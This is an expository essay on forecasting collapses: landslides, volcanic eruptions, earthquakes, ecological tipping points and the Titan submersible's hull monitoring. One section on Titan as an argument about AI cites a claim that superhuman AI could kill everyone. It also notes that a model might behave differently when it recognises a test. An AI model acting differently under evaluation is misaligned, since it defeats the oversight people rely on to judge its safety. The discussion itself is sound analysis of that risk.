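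The researchers chose the region and the starting date after the large earthquake had happened, and someone who tries enough circles on the map and enough starting dates will probably find a curve that fits. Earthquakes also cluster, because one sets off others, and a cluster late in the record looks like acceleration. *Improved tests reveal that the accelerating moment release hypothesis is statistically insignificant* (Hardebeck, Felzer and Michael, 2008) showed that earlier tests were biased. Some supporters had reported better results after replacing circles with regions based on how stress should build up around a fault, but the improvement disappeared in unbiased tests. Removing clusters from the records didn't make the evidence significant either. The paper recommended that future studies compare real records with artificial ones that contain the same sort of clustering but no precursor.

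*Precursory accelerating seismic moment release (AMR) in a synthetic seismicity catalog* (Robinson, Zhou and colleagues, 2005) used a simulation of 256 interacting faults, which avoids the gaps in real earthquake records. The acceleration curve fitted significantly before only 5 of the 18 largest simulated earthquakes.

Later work has not restored the idea. Guilhem (2013) notes doubts about both ways of choosing the region. Mignan (2018), in *Text Classification of the Precursory Accelerating Seismicity Corpus*, counted 86 papers on the subject from 1988 to 2010 but only 15 after that, and describes the field as in an "earthquake prediction winter". The explanation that small earthquakes cascade towards a critical point also became less common, with 58 per cent of the earlier papers assuming it or claiming to show it, compared with 20 per cent of the later ones.

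Mignan argues that averaging many earthquakes together could hide a real acceleration, because if the acceleration comes from stress building up on the main fault, its pattern may differ from one earthquake to the next. This is possible, but it makes the hypothesis harder to test, because the forecaster would need to know in advance what pattern to expect. Unlike someone monitoring a known slope, an earthquake forecaster also has to find the place as well as the time, and each extra choice made with hindsight makes an accidental fit more likely.

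### Critical slowing down

Critical slowing down is a different kind of precursor, which researchers look for while a system still seems stable. A ball in a bowl rolls back after a small knock. If the bowl gradually flattens, the ball returns more slowly and wanders further, until a small knock sends it over the edge. Ecologists and climate scientists look for similarly slow recovery and wider swings in fish stocks, lakes and climate records, as signs of an approaching tipping point into a different state.

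In the simplest version, a disturbance shrinks by a factor of e^(−k) each day, where k is the recovery rate, and random knocks of strength s keep arriving. The variance of the fluctuations is s²/(2k), and the correlation between one day's value and the next is e^(−k). If k falls from 1 to 0.25, the variance quadruples and the correlation rises from 0.37 to 0.78. These changes suggest the system is losing stability, but they alone aren't enough to predict when it will collapse.

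The signal has appeared in good experiments. *Early warning signals*, a review by Boettiger, Ross and Hastings (2013), describes yeast that recovered more slowly as its density approached the level at which the population collapses. In a larger test, researchers pushed a lake towards a sudden change by adding predatory fish, and saw warning signs when they compared it with a neighbouring lake. In both cases, though, the researchers had good reason to expect the kind of tipping point that follows a slowdown in recovery.

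Many abrupt changes happen without the usual warning signs of slower recovery and rising variance. In one simulated food chain, a small increase in environmental randomness wiped out the top predator, and no population's variance changed beforehand. In another model, the variance of a prey population fell as it approached collapse. A large outside shock can also cause a collapse when the system's ability to recover has not weakened. False alarms are possible too, because recovery can slow during a gradual change that involves no tipping point. Even when slowing does precede a collapse, it may appear in only one part of the system. Boettiger and colleagues cite a model in which it appeared among juvenile animals but not among adults or predators, and only when random disturbances affected the juveniles alone.

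Variance and correlation can fall before a collapse, even though a fall normally suggests growing stability. In *Critical speeding up as an early warning signal of regime switching*, Titus, Gelbaum and Watson (2019) simulated 5,000 populations whose territory was shrinking. Variance and correlation fell by more than half, and every population eventually collapsed. This is like a bowl becoming narrower without becoming deeper: the ball rolls back faster and wanders less, but the edge is also closer. If the bowl had deepened as it narrowed, the same statistics would have meant that the population was safer. A forecaster therefore needs a reasonable model of the system before deciding whether a rise or a fall is the bad sign.

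### The Titan submersible

OceanGate built the submersible Titan to take paying customers to the wreck of the Titanic, 3,840 metres down. Titan imploded on 18 June 2023, killing all five people aboard. Its hull was a carbon-fibre cylinder made of five layers, each about an inch thick and glued to the next. OceanGate had fitted the hull with eight acoustic sensors to detect cracking and sixteen strain gauges to measure how much it deformed under pressure. The company planned to retire the hull when the readings got worse.

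The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) describes the submersible's alarm in *Hull Failure and Implosion of Submersible Titan* (2025). Each sound above a set level counted as a hit. Thirty hits in one dive turned the pilot's display yellow, and fifty turned it red, which meant aborting the dive. The count reset to zero for each dive and excluded sounds at the surface. OceanGate had based the limits on an earlier hull and on scale models, none of them built the same way as the new hull. It assumed that the new hull would deteriorate gradually until it sounded like the old ones.

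On 15 July 2022, as Titan came up from its 80th dive, people on board and in a nearby boat heard a loud bang. The sensors recorded a burst of sound, and some of the strain readings jumped. Passengers and staff were told that the hull had shifted in its metal cradle. Stockton Rush, the chief executive, looked at the data and told the director of engineering, "Let's dive again and see what happens." A contractor who passed on passengers' concerns about the bang, along with other safety worries, had to leave the expedition early, according to extracts from the Coast Guard's investigation in Aerossurance's *OceanGate Titan*.

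OceanGate had plotted strain against time, which makes it hard to compare dives. The NTSB plotted it against depth, a standard way to study how a material responds to load. Through dive 80, strain rose in a straight line with depth. From dive 81 onwards, some gauges showed a curve in shallow water and the old straight line further down. Investigators concluded that layers of the hull had probably separated where there were gaps in the glue. The separated layers moved differently at shallow depths, but deeper down the pressure squeezed them together so that they behaved like an intact hull.

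The alarm missed this because the sensors, though they picked up some sounds on later dives, never picked up the kind that would have set it off. Three of the eight sensors recorded nothing on any of the 2022 dives that the NTSB reviewed. The strain data didn't show an acceleration either. They changed once, after dive 80, and then stayed the same through dives 81, 82 and 83, the first two of which reached the Titanic. The NTSB thinks the hull suffered further damage, of unknown origin, after dive 82. Titan spent part of the Canadian winter outdoors in a car park, and in 2023 a ship towed it about 2,900 nautical miles over open sea. The monitoring system ran only during dives, and the data from the last dive did not survive.

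An inverse-velocity plot would therefore have given no failure date, but it was possible to tell without one that the hull had changed. The NTSB found that OceanGate should have taken Titan out of service immediately after dive 80, eleven months before the implosion. The U.S. Coast Guard's *Coast Guard Marine Board of Investigation releases report on Titan submersible* (2025) likewise says that the company should have analysed the data and acted on them in 2022.

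Monitoring had worked for OceanGate in August 2020, when the company stopped a pressure-tank test of a one-third scale model at the equivalent of 2,500 metres because the readings showed that the model was about to fail. A similar model had imploded at 2,800 metres a few weeks earlier, so the engineers had a recent example of what failure looked like. They never tested a hull with glued layers to destruction, so they had no such example for Titan.

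### Titan as an argument about AI

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) that superhuman AI built with anything like current methods would kill everyone. On the book's website, in *Won't there be early warnings researchers can use to identify problems?*, they use Titan to explain why warning signs might not prevent this. They write that OceanGate answered its critics by pointing to its sensors, but had no mature theory of carbon-fibre hulls with which to judge which readings were dangerous. They think AI companies are in the same position, because they can measure how a model behaves now but have no theory to predict how its drives will change as it becomes more capable.

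The investigation supports part of this. OceanGate had no data on how such a hull fails, so it couldn't have worked out how many safe dives were left. But the company could have seen that something was wrong without a mature theory. People had heard the bang, the company's own graphs showed the jump in strain, and a standard plot would have shown that the change was permanent. A rule against diving again until someone had explained the change would have been enough. Yudkowsky and Soares also say the hull was probably "on the verge of collapse" after the bang, which goes further than the NTSB does. The hull survived two more dives to full depth, and the NTSB also blames later damage.

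Such a rule would be harder to apply to AI. A sound hull should respond to pressure in the same way on every dive, so any lasting change is suspicious. But developers change their models on purpose with each release, so a change in behaviour may be intended. A model might also behave differently when it recognises a test, as Yudkowsky and Soares point out, which a hull can't do. These differences make the comparison less exact and the outlook for AI warnings worse than it was for Titan's.

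Titan is a single case, famous because it ended in disaster, so it can't show how often people miss or ignore warnings. The scale model that OceanGate saved in 2020 attracted far less attention, although the same company was reading the sensors and had no better theory at the time. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that catching most problems isn't good enough when a single failure is lethal. That is true if the stakes are as high as they believe, but showing that they are requires evidence about AI.

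## How accurate are forecasts made before the collapse?

The NTSB plotted Titan's strain against depth after the hull had imploded, when it already knew there was something to find. Many tests of failure forecasts are also done after the failure. Intrieri and colleagues list 46 published applications of the methods to slopes, volcanoes, walls and laboratory specimens. In 23 of them the method was applied only after the event, and in 20 it was applied before. Two papers contain both kinds, and the review has no information for the remaining one.

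Live forecasts make up a smaller share of cases than of papers, because one hindcast study can cover dozens of old records. Forecasters worked live in about 34 cases and with hindsight in about 106, roughly 40 of which came from laboratories. Some disasters also appear in several papers. At least six papers, all published 25 or more years after the event, analyse the 1963 Vajont landslide, which fell into a reservoir and sent out a wave that killed about 2,500 people.

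Even some of the 20 live applications may not have produced a failure date in advance. For seven of the 20, the review gives either no method or a threshold, which can set off an alarm but doesn't produce a date. One of the other 13 is Saito's 1969 paper, but the Ooigawa wall fell nine years before Saito published that method.

Knowing the date of the collapse is only one advantage of hindsight. Intrieri and Gigli, in *Landslide forecasting and factors influencing predictability*, complain that papers which "predict" a collapse in retrospect often ignore whether the signs would have been unambiguous at the time and early enough to be useful. Satellite radar, for example, recorded clear tertiary creep before the 2017 Xinmo landslide in China, which claimed more than 100 victims, and before a slide that killed several workers in a copper mine. Intrieri and colleagues conclude that someone checking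 the data continuously could have forecast both. That may well be true, but that person would also have been checking thousands of other slopes, and we can't tell from two collapses how many of those would have looked just as alarming.

### Warnings that came first

The clearest cases of engineers using failure dates predicted from inverse velocity in real time come from open-pit mines, such as the three large failures that Rose and Hungr described, with lead times of two weeks to three months. Rose and Hungr use the forecast for contingency plans and repairs, and combine it with threshold speeds for running the mine. Forecasts used this way don't have to be right to the day. However, Rose and Hungr chose which cases to present, and mining companies have little reason to publish forecasts that failed.

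The best-known success in an open-pit mine relied on thresholds. On the evening of 10 April 2013, the Manefay slide brought down more than 50 million cubic metres of rock at the Bingham Canyon copper mine in Utah, in two avalanches about an hour and a half apart. The mine had watched the wall speed up for weeks and cleared the pit hours beforehand, so nobody was hurt. Intrieri and colleagues class the method as an empirical threshold, meaning that engineers compared the wall's movement with a limit based on experience. The debris travelled further than the engineers expected and buried trucks and shovels they had left in the pit.

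On 15 May 2012, about 210,000 cubic metres of rock fell from a slope above an industrial site at Preonzo in southern Switzerland. The authorities had evacuated the site and closed roads a few days earlier, after the slope's movement passed limits set in advance. Engineers also applied inverse velocity before the collapse, according to Intrieri and colleagues, but the authorities based the decision to evacuate on the limits.

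At Blatten, also in Switzerland, the authorities relied on geologists' judgement when they ordered about 300 residents to leave on 19 May 2025. Rock was breaking away from a peak above the village. The geologists first feared a single large rockslide, but the peak came down in pieces and debris piled up on the glacier below. The glacier collapsed on 28 May, nine days after the evacuation order, burying most of the village and killing one man.

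None of these three evacuations depended on a calculated date, so they have no forecast error in days to report. They worked because people left in time and stayed away until the collapse. Forecasters at Bingham Canyon and Blatten misjudged the size and form of the event, which an inverse-velocity plot doesn't predict.

### Replaying old collapses

Live forecasts are too few, and too selectively published, to give an average error. Researchers have therefore tested forecasting methods on records of past collapses, feeding in the measurements one at a time as if the slope were still standing.

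The methods rank fairly clearly when the analyst has the whole record. Over 75 past landslides, a version of inverse velocity that lets the slope fail at a finite speed did 23 per cent better on average than the plain version, while the SLO method did 87 per cent worse. The ratio of speed to acceleration, which is very sensitive to noise, had about seven to twelve times the error of inverse velocity. But a forecaster never has the whole record, and Sharifi, Macciotta and Hendry (2024) criticise most earlier studies for relying on it. In *A reliability evaluation of four landslide failure forecasting methods in real-time monitoring*, they tested the same four methods on 75 historical failures as a forecaster would use them in real time.

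Chen and colleagues ran a similar test of the straight-line method on their 70 rock slope failures and found that accuracy depended heavily on when the forecast was made. They used a number, m, to track how sharply each slope was accelerating. This number is 1 if movement since the onset of acceleration grows in proportion to time, and 2 if it grows with the square of time. They then estimated the typical error of forecasts made at different stages.

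| Measurements used | Average forecast | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Until m reached 1.5 | 7.3 days early | 9.7 days |
| Until m reached 2 | 3.4 days early | 3.6 days |
| Until m reached 2.5 | 2.1 days early | 2.6 days |
| Until m reached 3 | 2.1 days early | 2.7 days |
| All, up to the last one | 1.0 day early | 1.4 days |

Most of the improvement comes before m reaches 2.5. Chen and colleagues suggest starting to calculate dates once m passes 1.5 and treating them as fairly reliable above 2. The last row has the smallest error, but by then there may be very little time left. A week's error also matters more on a slope that accelerates for only days than on one that accelerates for months. Every slope in the database collapsed, so these figures apply only if we already know that a slope will fail.

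For a master's thesis, *Capturing and characterising pre-failure strain on failing slopes*, Froude (2011) compiled another database from a wide search of the literature, with 31 records of tertiary creep lasting from 37 minutes to almost nine years. Froude reports that a hyperbola, which gives a definite failure date, fit best in 86 per cent of cases, with α between 1.7 and 2.2.

That percentage depends on the fitting method. When Froude fitted curves to the speeds, α averaged only 1.40. It was below 1.5 for about two-thirds of the slopes, and nine were closest to an exponential, which gives no failure date. Fits to speeds and to inverse velocities can give different results for the same slope, because the first depends mostly on the fast readings near the end and the second mostly on the slow ones at the beginning.

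The slopes also sped up unevenly. Movement slowed in 61 of the 475 intervals between measurements, and 10 of the 31 slopes slowed at least once before collapsing. One of them, Roesgrenda slide A, slowed sharply just before it failed, which someone monitoring it could easily have taken as a sign that the danger was easing.

Froude then recalculated the forecasts as each new measurement came in, and found that they were more likely to be too early for slopes deforming in a brittle way. The averages in the table above are also all early, as we would expect from a straight line if α is often below 2. An early forecast is safer than a late one, but the date may pass without a collapse, and the people who evacuated then have to decide whether to trust the next date.

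Froude concludes that the database validates inverse velocity as a robust forecasting technique. I think this goes too far, because the thesis set out to collect examples of tertiary creep before a collapse. This excluded slopes that collapsed without accelerating or accelerated without collapsing, which would have counted against the method.

 

### When a newer forecast is worse

Chen and colleagues found that later forecasts are more accurate on average, but this pattern is less dependable for a single slope. Intrieri and Gigli studied 14 past landslides and one past volcanic event, calculating a new failure date each time the records supplied new data. They then plotted each forecast date against the time when a forecaster could have made it.

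At one pair of measuring points on Mount Beni, the forecasts from both Saito's and Fukuzono's methods oscillated around the true date of the collapse. The middle of the whole series was a better guide than the newest forecast, which could be at the top or bottom of a swing. Intrieri and Gigli think that someone looking at the series could have forecast the collapse from late November, about a month ahead.

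For the Avran valley landslide, by contrast, every forecast made with Saito's method from the end of September predicted too early a date for the collapse, and each new forecast gave a later date than the one before. A forecaster would have had no way to tell which date to believe.

The wrong value of α can produce this second pattern even with perfect measurements. Suppose a slope with an α of 1.5 will fail on day 100. For this α, a tangent always gives half the time left, so the forecast made on day 60 is day 80. The forecast made on day 80 is day 90, and the one made on day 90 is day 95. Each forecast is more accurate than the one before, so averaging them would give a worse result than using the latest.

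The order of the forecasts matters as well as their spread. Intrieri and Gigli point out that the same set of predicted failure dates has the same mean and standard deviation whether the dates swing back and forth or drift in one direction. A forecaster has some reason to average dates that swing, but should suspect the shape of the fitted curve if they drift steadily.

Intrieri and Gigli also scored each method from 1 to 5 on 38 sets of measurements from these cases. A method scored 1 if its forecasts never settled on a date and 5 if they clearly centred on the right one. Saito's method scored 119 out of a possible 190 points, Fukuzono's 115 and SLO 63. All three methods scored 5 on only four of the 38 sets, two of which came from artificial slopes in a laboratory. The scoring involves some subjective judgement and is only possible after the slope has collapsed.

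The choice of instrument affected the scores. Twenty sets of measurements from the same landslide, at Mount Beni, had combined scores ranging from 4 to 10 out of 15. Many of the low-scoring sets had a straight inverse-velocity line. Some instruments measured a crack at the side of the mass or inside it, which may not have moved the way the whole landslide did. The size of the slide and the brittleness of the material didn't reliably separate the predictable cases from the others.

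Forecasts can also settle on a wrong date. The Vajont slope sped up twice without collapsing, starting about 1,220 and 640 days before the disaster. When Chen and colleagues replayed those two episodes, the forecasts became steadier and their error ranges narrowed, as they would before a real collapse. Agreement among successive forecasts is therefore good evidence about the date only if the slope is actually heading for failure.

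### The errors in earthquake counts

Volcanologists often apply the failure forecast method to daily counts of small earthquakes, which adds a statistical problem. *Forecasting volcanic eruptions and other material failure phenomena* (Bell and colleagues, 2011) notes that researchers had routinely used the method in hindcasts but had never formally evaluated its performance. Bell and colleagues tested it on artificial data, laboratory experiments and volcano records. They found that the standard fit's assumptions about errors don't match the data, which makes its forecasts biased and imprecise.

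Suppose a volcano averages four earthquakes a day, so the true inverse rate is 0.25. By chance, one day might have two earthquakes and another six, giving inverse rates of 0.5 and 0.17. The quiet day's value is three times as far from the true one as the busy day's. A day with no earthquakes has no inverse rate. If the earthquakes happen independently and we leave out the days with none, the average inverse rate is 0.33 instead of 0.25.

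The distortion shrinks as the earthquakes become more frequent. At 40 a day, the average is less than 3 per cent too high. The distortion therefore raises the early part of the line more than the late part, so the line is too steep and reaches zero too soon. If there are four earthquakes a day ten days before an eruption and eight a day five days before, a line through the two average values reaches zero about a day too early. Individual forecasts would vary by much more than a day, because ordinary line fitting gives the noisy early points as much weight as the later ones.

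Bell and colleagues recommend a generalized linear model instead, a standard statistical method that can fit the curve while allowing for the way earthquake counts scatter. In their tests, its forecasts converged more accurately on the failure time. But a better fit helps only if the earthquakes follow the curve.

### How well do eruption forecasts perform?

The most famous run of successful forecasts was at Mount St Helens, where geologists in the early 1980s used earthquakes and measurements of the crater floor's deformation to announce most dome-building eruptions days or weeks ahead. The volcano kept erupting in much the same way, so they could learn from each eruption before the next.

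In *Predictability of volcano eruption*, Grasso and Zaliapin (2004) write that effective predictions are rare and that many studies report only one success at one volcano. They wanted to count misses and false alarms as well as successes, so they chose Piton de la Fournaise on the island of Réunion, where forecasters had conditions that few other volcanoes have matched. It erupted 15 times between 1988 and 2001, and its network of seismometers changed little over that period.

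A simple rule started an alarm when the number of earthquakes over the past few days passed a threshold. The alarm lasted for a fixed number of days, or until the volcano erupted. The best of the many versions tested used a five-day count and a five-day alarm. With alarms covering 20 per cent of the time, it caught 65 per cent of the eruptions, or about ten of 15. Random alarms covering the same share of the time would have caught about three.

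However, more than 90 per cent of the alarms were false. Twenty per cent of those 13 years is about 950 days, enough for roughly 190 five-day alarms, and only about ten of them would have come before an eruption. The earthquake rate was informative, but an eruption was still unlikely in the five days after an alarm. This was also a hindcast, in which Grasso and Zaliapin chose the best settings using the same 15 eruptions they scored the rule on, so the rule would probably do somewhat worse on new ones.

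Fitting a curve to each eruption would be difficult. Averaged over all 15 eruptions, the earthquake rate accelerated along a power law during the last 10 to 15 days, but a long-term pattern was hard to make out before any single eruption. The rate then jumped from fewer than 20 earthquakes a day to the equivalent of more than 2,000, and stayed roughly constant until lava reached the surface. This jump was the strongest signal, but no acceleration followed it from which to calculate an eruption date.

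Other volcanoes gave similarly mixed results. Grasso and Zaliapin cite work on Etna that found clusters of earthquakes in the 40 days before 9 of 11 flank eruptions, but no significant pattern before 10 summit eruptions. At Kilauea, an analysis of 29 eruptions found that the daily earthquake rate forecast them better than chance, which is a much weaker result than predicting the day of an eruption.

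At Piton de la Fournaise, an alarm triggered by the jump, set at 60 earthquakes a day, would have preceded all 15 eruptions, typically by a few hours. The burst of earthquakes lasted four hours on average, but it lasted only half an hour before the May 1988 eruption and 36 hours before one in 1998. The alarm would also go off when magma moved underground without reaching the surface. A few hours may be enough warning there because the eruptions mostly affect uninhabited ground. A town that needed several days to evacuate would have to use the earlier signal, and most of its alarms would be false.

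## Why do accelerating slopes produce false alarms?

Grasso and Zaliapin could count the false alarms at Piton de la Fournaise because they had 13 years of consistent records, including the quiet periods. Few slopes have records like that, but researchers have described several accelerations that ended without a collapse, in enough detail to show why they were false alarms.

### Marano: a false alarm or a good forecast?

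The Marano landslide in central Italy is an earth flow, a mass of soil that mostly creeps and occasionally speeds up. It has a volume of about 0.7 million cubic metres. Prolonged rain reactivated it in 2018, for the first time since 1996, and it was monitored with ground-based radar because it could have dammed a river.

Intrieri and colleagues describe how the flow accelerated strongly on the morning of 11 March. A straight line fitted to its inverse velocity reached zero at about 22:15 that evening. The line accounted for 95 per cent of the variation in the data (R² = 0.95). The flow reached its top speed, about 2.3 metres a day, at roughly the forecast time. It then held that speed, slowed on 13 March and almost stopped.

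The flow never moved faster than about 10 centimetres an hour, so for anyone expecting a collapse, this was a false alarm. Intrieri and colleagues argue that "failure" in an earth flow should mean an abrupt surge, which can do severe damage and is equivalent to a collapse for public safety. By that definition, the forecast was right almost to the hour.

Either definition is reasonable if the forecaster chooses it beforehand. At Marano the worry was that the flow might block the river, so the forecaster could have named a speed at which that might happen. But if a collapse and a surge both count as success once the outcome is known, hardly any outcome would count against the method, because every acceleration that ends has a peak. The timing is also less impressive if the forecast was made late in the day. The plot sagged slightly until 18:00 and then steepened, so a line drawn in the afternoon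 would probably have given a later time.

A high R² is also weaker evidence than it looks. Suppose a slope moves at 10 millimetres a day and speeds up by a quarter every day. This is exponential growth, which never reaches infinite speed. But a straight line fitted to the inverse velocities from day 0 to day 5 has an R² of 0.97, higher than at Marano, and predicts failure on day 7.1. On that day the slope would be moving at about 49 millimetres a day and still speeding up by a quarter every day.

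### Longer accelerations

La Clapière, in the French Alps, is a much larger landslide of about 50 million cubic metres. It moved about half a metre a year in the 1950s and 1.5 metres a year between 1975 and 1982, according to *Towards Landslide Predictions*. It began to speed up sharply in January 1986 and reached 90 millimetres a day in October 1987. Then it slowed, and by 1990 it was moving only slightly faster than before 1986.

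The early part of its inverse-velocity plot was close to a straight line. In a hindcast, one of the paper's methods gave a steady "failure" date from about half a year ahead, and that date was close to when the slope moved fastest. As at Marano, the forecast would have been right about the timing but wrong to call the event a failure. The same method broke down numerically on the Vajont data, so it can't distinguish a slope that will collapse from one that won't.

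At Veslemannen in Norway, the authorities evacuated people repeatedly before the slope fell in September 2019. If a warning counts as correct only when the slope falls within a few weeks, each evacuation that ended with the slope still standing was a false alarm. An archive that keeps only the last acceleration would record Veslemannen as one collapse with a clear precursor and omit several earlier accelerations that did not end in collapse.

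The 10-mile Slide in British Columbia has been moving for more than 40 years, and a highway and a railway cross it. *Displacement of a landslide retaining wall* (Carlà, Macciotta and colleagues, 2017) analyses surveys of a wall beside the track. The wall accelerated in early 2015 and then settled at a steady 3 to 9 millimetres a day for about a year. It accelerated again in June 2016, and one of its piles reached almost 16 millimetres a day, but by the end of September the movement had practically stopped. The second acceleration happened because contractors were drilling holes for 253 new piles to stabilise the slope, which temporarily raised the water pressure in the ground.

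### Why slopes speed up and then stop

Rain and melting snow are more common causes of a temporary acceleration than drilling. Water reduces friction on the slope's sliding surface until the water drains away. La Clapière sped up every spring when the snow melted, and again after heavy autumn rain. Lorenzo, Saturay and Solidum, of the Philippine Institute of Volcanology and Seismology, warn that active landslides tend to speed up and slow down in cycles, and that misreading these cycles can lead to many false alarms.

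Ignoring every acceleration that follows wet weather would be dangerous, because the weather may not fully explain it. Before 1986, the seasonal peaks at La Clapière stayed at or below about 30 millimetres a day. The 1987 peak was three times as high, although neither the snowmelt nor the rain was unusual. A model that predicted the landslide's speed from the river's flow worked for 1982 to 1986 but didn't reproduce the 1987 surge. A forecaster who blamed the weather for that surge would have been right that the slope wouldn't collapse, but for the wrong reason. New faults appeared in the landslide from 1987 onwards, and the paper suggests that the acceleration itself may have broken the mass into blocks, which then rested on fresh surfaces with a better grip.

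A slope can also stop accelerating because friction rises as it slides faster, which is how Intrieri and colleagues explain Marano. Some researchers think they can recognise such slopes from the shape of the plot, because inverse velocity should fall in a straight line when new cracks are growing and flatten out when the mass is sliding on an old surface. The 10-mile Slide, which is part of an ancient earth flow, fits this pattern. But Intrieri and Gigli found flattening curves in brittle slopes that were breaking for the first time, and straight lines in old landslides that had started to move again.

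Fitting the friction model directly has not solved the problem either. The researchers gave it the Vajont measurements as they would have arrived. From day 30 to day 55 of the 70-day record, it mostly predicted a runaway. After that it mostly classified the slope as stable, though the collapse was only days away.

Old, slow earth flows can still become dangerous. Intrieri and colleagues mention the Attachie landslide in Canada, which deformed gradually for a long time and then turned into an extremely rapid flow of 6.4 million cubic metres.

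### False alarms from the monitoring

Sometimes the graph doesn't match the slope's actual movement. Radar measures ground movement from a shift in the returning waves, and if the ground moves too far between scans, the shift becomes ambiguous. This produced a tall false spike in the Marano data at around 21:00. *Failure Prediction of Open-Pit Mine Landslides Containing Complex Geological Structures* (2024) lists digging, heavy vehicles and other human activity among the other sources of noise in mines.

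Picking the wrong onset of acceleration can also create a false alarm. Zavodni and Broadbent's data suggest a rule that a slope collapses at about 52 times its speed at onset. If we use La Clapière's average speed in the 1950s, about 1.4 millimetres a day, the rule gives a collapse speed of 71 millimetres a day, which the slope passed in the summer of 1987 without collapsing. If we use the average from 1975 to 1982 instead, the rule gives about 214 millimetres a day, which the slope never reached, so there is no false alarm.

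*Definition and application of a multi-criteria algorithm to identify landslide acceleration phases* (Valletta, Carri and Segalini, 2022) describes a program meant to take the guesswork out of this step. The program first checks that four speeds in a row are positive, then whether the speed is rising, whether its curve bends upwards and whether the bend is getting sharper. Each of the last three checks has to succeed for at least three of four consecutive readings, so one bad reading can't hide a real acceleration.

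They tried other settings on records from the New Tredegar landslide. Accepting a proportion below three in four produced more false detections, as did fitting the curve to more than ten readings. Requiring more readings gave almost the same onset date but took longer to confirm it, which left less lead time.

Finally, people often choose thresholds knowing they will cause false alarms. At the Ruinon rockslide in Italy, engineers calculated the speeds that the slope should reach 30, 15 and 7 days before a collapse, and used them for three levels of alert. When α is 2, speed is inversely proportional to the time left, so the 30-day speed is less than a quarter of the 7-day speed, and many more temporary accelerations will reach it. A cautious threshold can still be the right choice if a missed collapse would do far more harm than a needless evacuation.

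### What an archive of collapses can't show

Intrieri and colleagues compiled a table of roughly 140 cases, of which only five are labeled "non-failure", meaning that the slope moved as if in tertiary creep but never collapsed. Four come from a study of one open-pit mine and the fifth from Saito.

This makes it hard to judge alarm rules based on such records. In 40 slope failures at coal mines, for example, the acceleration over the last three hours before collapse was always about seven times the acceleration over the last 24. Carlà and co-authors proposed an alarm that goes off when the ratio approaches seven, as a sign that collapse is about three hours away. But all 40 slopes collapsed, so we can't use these records to estimate how often a slope reaches a ratio of seven and then settles down.

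Most collapses may follow an acceleration even if most accelerations don't lead to a collapse. *Early Warning Signals and the Prosecutor's Fallacy* (Boettiger and Hastings, 2012) compares overlooking this to a well-known mistake in court. In a Californian trial, a mathematics instructor testified that fewer than 1 person in 12 million would match the culprit's description. The jury convicted a man who matched it, and the state's Supreme Court reversed the verdict in 1968. A random innocent person is very unlikely to match, but among millions of people several might, so someone who matches may still be innocent.

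Boettiger and Hastings also found that choosing records by their outcome can make a useless signal look good. They simulated animal populations that die out if their numbers fall below a threshold. Conditions in the simulation never changed, so no population was approaching a tipping point, but 266 collapsed by chance. They then searched the records from just before each collapse for rising variance and correlation, the usual signs of critical slowing down. Many of the 266 showed a significantly stronger rise than otherwise identical populations that survived.

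The signs appeared because a population can only cross the threshold through several losses in quick succession, and a run of losses looks like a trend. Someone who saw the same signs at the time would have had little reason to predict a collapse, because the population was still likely to return to its normal size. A follow-up paper, *No early warning signals for stochastic transitions* (2013), extends the argument to any unusually large swing, including those that end in recovery. A stricter method that fits a specific model of an approaching tipping point gave no false signals in the 266 collapses, but Boettiger and Hastings warn that it may also be subject to the bias.

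Slopes don't usually collapse by pure chance, and cracking and friction both explain why they accelerate before they collapse. The simulation therefore casts doubt on judging a warning method by a collection of disasters, not on acceleration as a precursor.

The obvious remedy is to study systems that survived as well as those that failed. Proverbio, Weinans and colleagues (2026) did this with honey bee colonies in *Critical slowing down in hive temperature does not provide actionable early warnings*. Models of colony collapse predict critical slowing down, and hive temperatures showed the expected trends. But these trends did little to distinguish the colonies that later collapsed from those that survived. A falling average temperature did slightly better, but still poorly. If the researchers had recorded only the colonies that collapsed, they might have reported a working early warning.

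### How many alarms come true

Suppose 5 per cent of accelerations end in collapse, and an alarm goes off for 90 per cent of these and 10 per cent of the rest. These figures are invented, but most people would call such an alarm good. Out of 1,000 accelerations, it goes off for 45 of the 50 that end in collapse and 95 of the 950 that don't. Only 45 of its 140 alarms, or 32 per cent, are true.

Suppose we test the same alarm on an archive of 135 collapses and 5 non-failures, about the mixture in the table by Intrieri and colleagues. On average it goes off for 121.5 of the collapses and 0.5 of the non-failures, so more than 99 per cent of its alarms are true. The share is this high because the archive contains hardly any non-failures, the only cases that can produce a false alarm.

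The base rate probably varies widely from place to place. If one acceleration in five ends in collapse, 69 per cent of the alarms are true, but if only one in a hundred does, 8 per cent are.

Five non-failures are also too few to measure how often an alarm goes off wrongly. Even if it stayed silent for all five, its real false-alarm rate could be as high as 45 per cent, at the 95 per cent confidence level. To show that the rate is below 10 per cent, we would need 29 non-failures with no false alarms. *Quantifying Limits to Detection of Early Warning for Critical Transitions* (2012) recommends plotting the share of real events that an alarm catches against its false-alarm rate, for every possible threshold. The curve shows how much the false-alarm rate rises as the alarm catches more events, but drawing it for real slopes requires the non-failures that the archives lack.

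### Remedies

Adding a second sensor seems an easy way to raise the share of alarms that are true. If both sensors have the error rates in the example and the alarm sounds only when both signal a collapse, it catches about 40 of the 50 collapses and gives only 9 or 10 false alarms. That makes 81 per cent of the alarms true, but the system misses about five more collapses than it would with one sensor.

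Requiring several sensors to agree works only if their errors are independent. It helps with noise, but much less when the slope really does speed up for a while. At the 10-mile Slide, all ten piles in the central part of the wall showed both accelerations, so ten sensors would have agreed even though the slope did not fail.

The direction of movement can help separate real sliding from noise. The central piles moved steadily downhill in nearly the same direction, whereas the directions measured at the edges, where the movement was small, varied widely. One pile near the edge began to move in a consistent direction about three months before it sped up, which suggested that the landslide was spreading.

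Carlà and colleagues also used the 10-mile Slide, a slope that didn't fail, to test the failure window, which is the range of dates calculated from a short and a long moving average. They report that the window would have given no false alarms. In the horizontal measurements, the acceleration lost its trend before the window opened, by an average of 29 days in the first episode and 15 days in the second.

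However, it holds only if nobody acts before the window opens. In the vertical measurements from the second episode, the average margin was nine days, and at one pile it was five. Anyone who needed ten days to prepare would have had to start, and would have prepared for nothing. The researchers note that the second acceleration generally fell between the 15-day and 7-day thresholds used at Ruinon, so a 15-day alert would have gone off. They also identified the end of the first acceleration in hindsight, probably because surveys were infrequent then.

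Other methods are meant to define what is abnormal for a particular slope. *Alert threshold assessment based on equivalent displacements* compares a suspicious movement with the slope's earlier data and treats the movement as a possible false alarm if the two don't differ significantly. The paper reports that this check worked well on examples that included both false alarms and real collapses, but advises using it alongside other methods.

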